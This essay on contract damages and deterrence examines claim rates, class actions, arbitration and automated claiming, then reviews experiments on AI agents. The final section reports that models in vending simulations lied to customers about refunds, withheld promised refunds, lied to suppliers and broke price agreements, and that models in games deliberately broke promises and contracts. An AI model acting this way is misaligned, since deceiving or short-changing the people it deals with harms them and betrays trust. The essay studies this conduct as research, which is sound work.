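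In the breach formula, *q* is 0.005, so the retailer expects to pay 4 cents per customer. Short-changing customers only moves money from them to the retailer, but the retailer would also profit from breaches that waste a lot. If it promises to pack fruit in ice and leaves the ice out, it saves 50 cents per order and spoils $8 worth of fruit. Over a million orders, it saves $500,000 and expects to pay $40,000, while the retailer and its customers together are $7.5 million worse off.

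A customer who wins against a rich retailer can normally collect, so the total the retailer pays depends on how many people claim and how much each gets.

### Raising the award to make up for missing claims

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the party that caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, uses the term "multiplier principle" for the rule that sets damages at the loss divided by the chance of having to pay. The retailer's multiplier is 200, so each successful customer should receive $1,600. Paying the 5,000 claimants would then cost the retailer $8 million, the same amount it gained.

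But an award of $1,600 gives every customer a reason to spend $40 on a claim. If half of them did, the retailer would owe $800 million for a loss of $8 million. A court would have to predict how many people will claim once they hear about the award. If one customer in ten would claim for an award of $80, the retailer would owe $8 million, the same amount as the loss.

Courts seldom apply a multiplier to a plain breach of contract, and for most breaches Polinsky and Shavell's principle gives them no reason to. A buyer whose $2,000 order doesn't arrive will notice and has enough at stake to complain. The principle supports a multiplier for breaches that customers overlook or write off, but the US Constitution limits how large it can be. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be valid, though it left room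 for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes a small loss.

A federal appeals court used that leeway later the same year, in a case about a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. It upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two guests, about 37 times the $5,000 each had received in compensation. Richard Posner, by then a judge, wrote the opinion and gave the multiplier principle as one of his reasons. The guests had a contract with the motel, but they won punitive damages because its conduct was also a tort.

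Legislators can set a minimum award. New York, for example, gives the victim of a deceptive business practice at least $50. If one customer in 200 claimed $50, the retailer would pay an average of 25 cents for each $8 it took. Such laws also tend to require deception, which a breach of contract may not involve.

### How many people claim

The most detailed evidence comes from the *Arbitration Study* (2015) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency. Congress had told the CFPB to study contract clauses that send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. The CFPB examined arbitration records, federal court files and small-claims filings, mostly from 2010 to 2012, and surveyed 1,007 credit card holders.

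Tens of millions of people had contracts with arbitration clauses, but the main arbitration provider's records show that consumers alone filed an average of only 411 cases a year across six markets, including credit cards, payday loans and car loans. About 25 cases a year involved a consumer's claim for $1,000 or less. Arbitrators decided 19 of the 52 such cases that began in 2010 and 2011, and awarded the consumer something in four of those 19.

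Few consumers sued credit card companies in small-claims court. In areas with a combined population of about 85 million, consumers filed fewer than 870 claims in 2012 against the companies behind roughly 80% of credit card lending. The same companies filed more than 41,000 cases against individuals, probably nearly all to collect debts. The CFPB also asked cardholders what they would do about a fee they knew was wrong. They rarely considered a formal claim, even after customer service had failed to help.

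These figures show that formal claims for small sums were rare, but they don't give a claim rate, because nobody knows how many customers had a valid claim. Critics of the study also objected that it has no data on what consumers received when they settled in arbitration. Some customers with valid claims presumably got their money back by complaining. Such refunds help the people who ask for them but do little to deter a seller, because a retailer that returns $8 to everyone who complains still keeps the money of everyone who doesn't.

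Evidence from European air travel comes closer to a claim rate, because the law fixes what an airline owes. For a long delay or late cancellation within its control, an airline generally owes each passenger between €250 and €600, depending mainly on the distance. Euroconsumers' *Air Passenger Rights Regulation arrives but frustrations will remain* cites a European Commission estimate that only 45% to 50% of the passengers entitled to compensation claim it. Even if airlines paid all those claims, they would keep about half of what they owe. The claim rate for $8 is probably far lower, since there is less to gain and no official tariff.

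Claiming compensation from airlines could become easier. In its *APR 2025 trilogue recommendations* (2026), the European Passengers' Federation supports pre-filled claim forms and automatic compensation. The European Parliament adopted amendments to the air passenger rules in January 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026). ERA, a trade association for regional airlines, opposes combining mandatory pre-filled forms with a strict three-hour delay threshold. Its *Revision of EU passenger rights* cites a consultancy's estimate that the proposed revisions could raise the industry's yearly regulatory burden from €8.1 billion to over €15 billion. ERA has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate covers more than the forms. But if the forms would add much to airlines' costs, that is partly because many passengers don't now claim what they are owed.

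### Class actions and the contracts that exclude them

In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. A lawyer who wouldn't take an $8 case may take an $8 million class action for a share of the money. The CFPB examined 419 class settlements in consumer finance from 2008 to 2012. Its incomplete data showed that companies had paid or agreed to pay at least $1.1 billion in cash to at least 34 million people, or roughly $32 each. In the settlements where the CFPB could compare lawyers' fees with cash payments, the fees made up 24% of the cash companies paid out.

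Most class members don't collect from a settlement if they have to file a claim. In the 105 settlements for which the CFPB could calculate a claims rate, the median was 8%. The average weighted by class size was 4%, or 11% without one class of 190 million people. About 130 settlements paid some or all members automatically.

The terms of the settlement also affect how well it deters breaches. If the retailer agrees to pay $8 to each customer who files a form, and 8% do, it pays $640,000 of the $8 million it gained. If it pays every customer automatically, or puts $8 million into a fund for whoever applies, it gives up the whole gain. But many class actions never reach a class settlement. Of the cases that began between 2010 and 2012, about 15% had an approved class settlement by the end of the CFPB's review, and none had gone to trial.

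Companies can also rule out class actions by contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained that AT&T had advertised phones as free and then charged $30.22 in sales tax. California law would have made a ban on class claims unenforceable in such a case, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode it. AT&T's contract promised at least $7,500, about 250 times the disputed tax, to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last written offer. AT&T could avoid paying this apparent damages multiplier by offering $30.22 to each customer who complained, and could still keep the money it had charged everyone else.

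Businesses are in the same position as consumers. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants wanted to bring an antitrust class action. Each could recover at most $38,549, but the expert evidence would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The Court still enforced the ban on class proceedings, reasoning that the merchants had a right to bring their claims even if the claims weren't worth the expense. A small supplier that sells through a large company's AI agent could face the same obstacle.

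Nearly all the arbitration clauses the CFPB studied barred class proceedings. According to the CFPB's summary of the study, card issuers with arbitration clauses invoked them in 65% of the class actions they faced, though companies rarely invoked them in individual lawsuits.

Fewer than 7% of cardholders with an arbitration clause realised that they couldn't sue in court. The CFPB also compared card issuers that had dropped their clauses with others that made no change, and found no statistically significant evidence that dropping them raised prices. These findings make it harder to defend the clauses on the ground that customers get lower prices in return, as Markovits and Schwartz argue about commercial buyers who accept weaker remedies. The CFPB later issued a rule on arbitration agreements, but Congress and the president overturned it in 2017.

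Under the European Union's newer system of representative actions, an approved organisation can sue on behalf of many people. *Opportunities and difficulties for strategic litigation to advance digital rights* predicts that this system will open new routes to court, but that the rules on who may sue could make some of them unusable.

### Mass arbitration and regulators

Lawyers have used arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them through mass arbitration, in which a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once and the company must pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers. Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its customer terms in 2021, after lawyers had filed about 75,000 claims.

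Suppose the retailer must pay a $300 fee for each claim. The 5,000 customers who claim $8 each would then cost it $1.54 million, and 26,000 claims would cost it all it had gained. The fee works as a multiplier, but a crude one, because the company pays it whether or not the customer is right. Arbitration providers have since reduced their fees for mass filings, and some companies have rewritten their clauses so that arbitrators hear the claims in batches.

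| What happens after a million customers lose $8 each | What the retailer pays, before its own legal costs |
|---|---|
| One in 200 claims and receives $8 | $40,000 |
| A class settlement pays $8 to the 8% who file a form | $640,000 |
| One in 200 claims in arbitration, with a $300 fee per case | $1.54 million |
| Half claim and receive $8 | $4 million |
| A class settlement pays everyone automatically | $8 million |
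| One in 200 claims and receives $1,600 | $8 million |

A regulator can act even if no customer makes a claim, and can sometimes obtain refunds for people who never noticed a loss. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked at 1,150 public enforcement actions in consumer finance and found no matching private class action for 88% of them.

Enforcement of European privacy rules offers some evidence of what regulators can achieve when a wrong is small and widespread. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) measures how many websites let visitors reject tracking cookies. In France, a further 21.69% of websites began to comply by September 2022, after the data protection authority had acted against Google and Meta. Spain's authority has handled 74 cookie cases and imposed about €37 million in fines, and by 2024 about 43% of Spanish sites complied. The researchers conclude that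 regulators' activity has a measurable effect, although other changes may have contributed. Even Denmark, which had the highest rate in 2024, reached only about 61%. Anyone can see whether a website has a "reject" button, but a regulator would need the retailer's records to find a million missing payments of $8.

### When software makes the claims

AI can also help the people who lose money. A customer's own agent could compare each delivery with the order, notice an $8 shortfall and write the complaint. If this reduced the cost of claiming from $40 to 50 cents, every customer who noticed such a loss would have a reason to claim.

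The best evidence for this effect comes from a dispute about fonts. Many websites loaded fonts from Google's servers, and doing so sent Google each visitor's IP address. In January 2022 a Munich court awarded a visitor €100 for this breach of European data protection law. LfD Niedersachsen's *Abmahnungen zu Datenschutzverstößen auf Webseiten vermeiden*, a notice from a German data protection authority, reports that private individuals and lawyers then sent large numbers of demands based on the ruling. In Austria, one lawyer acting for one client sent three waves of letters in July and August. According to WKO's *Schadenersatzforderung wegen Google Fonts*, a presentation from the country's economic chamber, the letters soon reached several hundred businesses, including pharmacies, newspapers and doctors.

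Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, studied the effect of the Austrian campaign, in which the lawyer used automated tools to find violations. They followed 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries for two years and compared the change in Austria with the change elsewhere, to avoid crediting the letters with a trend common to all the countries. Within three months, the share of Austrian sites in violation fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the research, also titled *Automated Private Enforcement*, site owners responded both to letters they received (specific deterrence) and to the risk of receiving one (general deterrence).

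This is strong evidence that cheap claims can change behaviour quickly, but it may not apply to small breaches of contract. A program can check a stranger's website for Google's fonts, but usually only the buyer and seller can see whether the seller kept the contract. The lawyer could also point to an award of €100 for a very small harm, while a customer who has lost $8 can ordinarily claim only $8.

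Website owners may also have paid demands that were legally weak. In *Endurteil v. 30.03.2023* (2023), the Munich court LG München I held that the sender of one such demand had no right to damages. Mimikama's *Google Fonts Abmahnung* reports that Berlin prosecutors were investigating a lawyer and his clients over a similar German campaign, on suspicion of attempted fraud and possibly attempted blackmail. The prosecutors had received about 420 complaints and secured more than €300,000. A site owner who pays to settle a demand may also change the site, so a fall in violations doesn't show that the demands were fair.

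Max Planck Law warns that rules now enforced too little could soon be enforced too much, because sending a legal threat costs almost nothing. Earlier writers made a similar objection to agents that comply perfectly with every law. The danger is greatest where the law already multiplies awards, as with the $1,600 payment. Lawmakers have recognised this problem in class actions. Nearly half the class cases in the CFPB's study sought only fixed statutory damages, under laws that cap the total a class can recover. As claiming gets cheaper, lawmakers would need to reduce multipliers or set similar caps for large numbers of individual claims.

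People already appear to be using AI to bring cases without a lawyer. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises companies on such claims, describes a growing number of them and says many of the claimants pick out companies with arbitration clauses. The firm is giving its clients' side, and we can't tell from a rise in filings how many of the claims are sound.

As cheaper claiming leads more customers to claim, ordinary damages deter some breaches much sooner than others. Leaving out the ice saves the retailer only 50 cents per order, so it stops being profitable once more than one customer in 16 claims $8. Taking $8 in cash remains profitable until every customer claims. If customers' agents recovered 90% of the money, the retailer would still keep $800,000. Raising the award to about $8.90 per claim, a modest penalty on top of the refund, would remove that profit.

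### What AI adds to an old practice

Large companies could breach a million contracts in the same way long before they had AI agents. A phone company's billing system can add the same charge to every account, and a standard contract can take away every customer's right to join a class action. If a retailer applies the same policy to every order, the loss is the same whether it uses an AI agent or an ordinary billing program.

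AI could make a difference by helping a retailer short-change only the customers who are unlikely to claim. Suppose half of the million customers always claim and the other half never do. A retailer that short-changes everyone takes $8 million and pays back $4 million. If its agent can predict from past messages who will claim, it can short-change only the others, take $4 million and pay back nothing. The average claim rate would then be a poor measure of deterrence, because the customers who claim would no longer protect those who don't. Companies can make such predictions with ordinary statistics, but an AI agent can also test each customer's patience during a conversation.

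Such differences could also make a class action harder, because American courts allow one only if the members' claims have enough in common. A million identical charges easily meet that test, but a million separate conversations with different promises and shortfalls might not. If every copy of the agent followed the same instruction, though, a single log file might be enough evidence to prove the whole case.

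AI also lets smaller businesses commit breaches on this scale. A firm with three employees could run agents that deal with a million customers, and it would have fewer staff who might object or report the breaches. It might also be unable to repay $8 million if customers claimed.

### Measuring whether claims keep up

The share of customers' losses that sellers pay back is a better measure of whether customers are catching up than the number of claims alone, because making claims easier encourages unfounded claims as well as sound ones. Researchers could estimate this share by placing orders with a random sample of sellers, checking each delivery against the contract, and giving a randomly chosen half of the buyers an AI agent that makes claims for them.

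If sellers repaid more to buyers with agents and short-changed all buyers less often over time, automated claiming would be deterring breaches. If sellers instead learned which buyers had agents and short-changed only the rest, automated claiming would protect only its users. Researchers should also record how often sellers pay mistaken claims, since a high rate would suggest excessive enforcement.

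Existing records could show earlier whether small breaches are becoming more expensive for the companies that commit them. If airlines have to send passengers pre-filled claim forms, the Commission could repeat its estimate of how many passengers claim. In the United States, arbitration providers could publish the number of consumer claims for $1,000 or less and the share that succeed. There were about 25 such claims a year in the markets the CFPB studied. If that number rose into the tens of thousands and the success rate held steady, small breaches would be getting more expensive.

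## What AI agents do when breaking an agreement costs them nothing

An AI agent that seeks only to maximize its seller's profit will break a contract whenever that is more profitable and nobody is likely to make the seller pay. An agent built to keep its word would deliver anyway. Researchers have started to test which description fits current models, but few have studied breach of contract directly. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites only one study of opportunistic breach between AI agents in its literature review. The other experiments involved refunds, price agreements or simple games, and none included a court that could order damages.

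### A simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and spends a simulated year running a vending machine business. TechFeed reports that the model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and that its score is its final bank balance. Its instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance, according to Claude World.

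In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a record average balance of just over $8,000. In one run, a simulated customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar. The model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. Its notes at the end of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a saving. Andon Labs' account, quoted by Inc., includes "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's tactics.

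Before keeping the money, the model compared the risk of bad reviews or an escalated complaint with the time a refund would take. It judged the consequences of breaking its promise to be small. In a real shop, Bonnie would probably have had a claim for the expired bar even without the promise, though few people would sue over $3.50.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the earlier deceptive behaviour but earned less. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor.

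In July three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one of the three models broke 11 agreements and the other two broke three between them. But price-fixing is illegal, so no court would award damages for breaking such an agreement, and customers gain when somebody undercuts it. Sol's price cut shows that a model may not keep its word, but not that it would break a contract that a court would enforce.

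In these competitions, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in total over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Sol refunded $655 and still came first. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests, because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 did not falsely promise refunds but left valid complaints unanswered. Treating customers properly cost Sol little, since its refunds averaged about $109 per run and its final balance was about $7,400.

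The instructions may explain much of this conduct. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests, says that in one competition the prompt also threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. The models may also have known that no real customer would lose money. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe 2026) reports that the model worked out it was in a simulation. A model that keeps $3.50 owed to a simulated customer might therefore still refund a real one.

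### Promises in one-round games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do. The model then chose its move in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement.

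In one game, each player has five tokens and can put some of them into a shared pool, which grows by half and is split equally. With three players, someone who promises five tokens and gives none ends up 2.5 tokens better off than if they had kept the promise, and each of the others ends up 2.5 worse off. Across all the games, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

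Some broken promises in these games resemble efficient breach, because they benefit the player without harming the group as a whole. For example, if two players have both announced that they will volunteer for a task that needs only one, either can back out without hurting anyone. The models took 72.9% of such opportunities, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain by harming the group. This could mean that the models take the group's total payoff into account, but the two figures come largely from different games, so the gap may only reflect which games were easier to work out.

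Another AI model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models being tested, the reasoning usually showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise, and some of it never mentioned the announcement. An agent that overlooks its promise can't weigh the damages for breaking it. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model may consider things it doesn't write down.

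The prompt also told the models to maximise their own outcome, and the researchers chose what the models announced. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. I find this unconvincing, because a person who always keeps their own promises might feel free to ignore one that someone else made for them.

### A catering contract

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, a customer pays a caterer in six instalments, and the caterer delivers pizza, pasta and soup in the five weeks between payments. Three models played each role under 180 different contracts. The other party was a program that performed its side of the contract until the model broke it, then stopped.

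| Model | Broke the contract first as customer | Share of these that were deliberate | Broke the contract first as caterer | Share of these that were deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

A model read the agent's reasoning to judge whether each breach was deliberate. It left out cases without usable reasoning, including more than a third of Sol's breaches as a customer. Gemini's breaches as a caterer were mostly planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran out of ingredients or money. Contract difficulty doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

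Sol usually paid every instalment except the last, which it withheld once all the food had arrived. If it had missed an earlier payment, it would have lost the remaining deliveries. It kept the contract in 83% of payment weeks, which matches missing one payment in six. Its average payoff was $366, compared with $344 for a program that kept the contract.

In one game, Opus 5, playing a caterer, made deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that it would lose less by forgoing those payments than by performing. This is the calculation in the breach formula, with lost payments in place of damages. Opus 5's calculation left out the customer's loss, which the caterer didn't have to pay.

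These models had the same incentive as a judgment-proof seller, but the prompt may again have shaped the result. Under its instructions, their priority was to maximise profit or personal benefit, payments could be as low as $0, and no refunds were possible. The models also hadn't negotiated the contracts themselves. The game had no damages, so it can't show what they would have done if breach had cost them money.

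### Whether a penalty changes what agents do

Sajja and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. In another, they told it that the game was repeated, so it might lose future contracts with the same party if it breached. With such additions, the models broke the contract first in 2.8% to 13.1% of games, compared with 16% to 90% without them. The models also earned less, particularly as caterers.

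The first sentence is a simple form of the design approach, and the second describes a penalty. Both reduced breaches, so the result doesn't favour either approach. The models were only warned of the penalty, because they never played another game in which they could lose business. They may have treated the warning as a hint about what their users wanted. But advice to plan ahead had no significant effect, so the models weren't responding to just any extra sentence.

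Opus 5 and Sol broke the contract first more often when its story and sums changed, even though the best decisions stayed the same. Sajja and colleagues turned the catering contract into one for AI computing services and multiplied every sum by 1,000. Opus 5's rate rose from 32% of games to 57% and Sol's from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's barely changed. These rates combine both roles and several kinds of opponent, so they differ from those in the table. If the models simply weighed costs, this change should have made no difference. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) explains that under the classical theory of deterrence, compliance depends on how large and how likely a penalty is, not on wording.

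An experiment with actual penalties had a different result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player, so contributing helped the group but left the giver with less. The option of punishing each other raised last-round contributions by about twelve tokens among human players, but lowered contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among language models of several sizes.

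This doesn't show that an AI agent would ignore damages. The players had made no promises, and the models were poor at punishing. Some punished the largest contributor in the first round, before anyone had done anything wrong. A player can't learn to cooperate when the wrong players are punished, whereas a court orders the party in breach to pay.

Other models cooperate well in similar games without relying much on punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. The paper questions whether the models understand deterrence at all. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to having to pay damages.

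A small penalty could even make breach more likely. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* cites a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for arriving late. Similarly, if an agent would keep a contract out of something like obligation, a deposit of 10 against a loss of 50 might lead it to calculate whether breach is worthwhile instead. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI agents and contracts.

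### An experiment that would separate the views

A better experiment would give an AI agent a contract to sell an item for 100 to a buyer who values it at 150, and have rival buyers offer between 100 and 200. The researchers would vary the agent's funds and the chance of a judgment for 50 in damages, and record the lowest offer that led the agent to break the contract. The agent would pay out its sales revenue before any judgment, so the buyer could collect only from the agent's original funds.

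| How the agent decides | Certain judgment, funds of 50 | Certain judgment, funds of 10 | 30% chance of judgment, funds of 50 | No chance of judgment, funds of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs what the seller expects to pay | Sells above 150 | Sells above 110 | Sells above 115 | Sells above 100 |
| Ignores damages | Sells above 100 | Sells above 100 | Sells above 100 | Sells above 100 |
| Keeps the contract unless the buyer releases it | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |

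In the last column, an agent that weighs damages acts the same as one that ignores them, because both take any better offer. Most existing experiments on broken promises resemble that column. An agent following the pay-first rule would sell above 150 and send the buyer 50 even when no court could make it pay.

Each agent should face the same choices under three instructions: to maximise profit, to run the shop well, and to keep its contracts. If agents break contracts only under the first, much of the existing evidence reflects the prompt. The researchers should also describe the same choice in several ways, since changing the description from catering to computing had a large effect on Opus 5.

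Some of the trades should involve real buyers and small sums of real money, with the researchers reimbursing any losses. This would make it harder for an agent to dismiss the deal as a simulation, and a broken agreement could be a real breach of contract. The researchers could also remove the chance of a judgment halfway through the experiment. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking among simulated agents, found no earlier study that tested how withdrawing enforcement partway through affects compliance.

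If agents refused offers below 150 when the seller had to pay in full, but accepted them when it didn't, damages and deposits would be influencing the agents directly. The argument for A-corps depends on AI managers responding this way. If the agents accepted every offer above 100 whatever the penalty, damages could work only by giving principals a reason to change the agents' instructions. If agents told to keep their contracts still delivered to real buyers, with no chance of a judgment and no sign of a test, the case for relying on their design would be much stronger.
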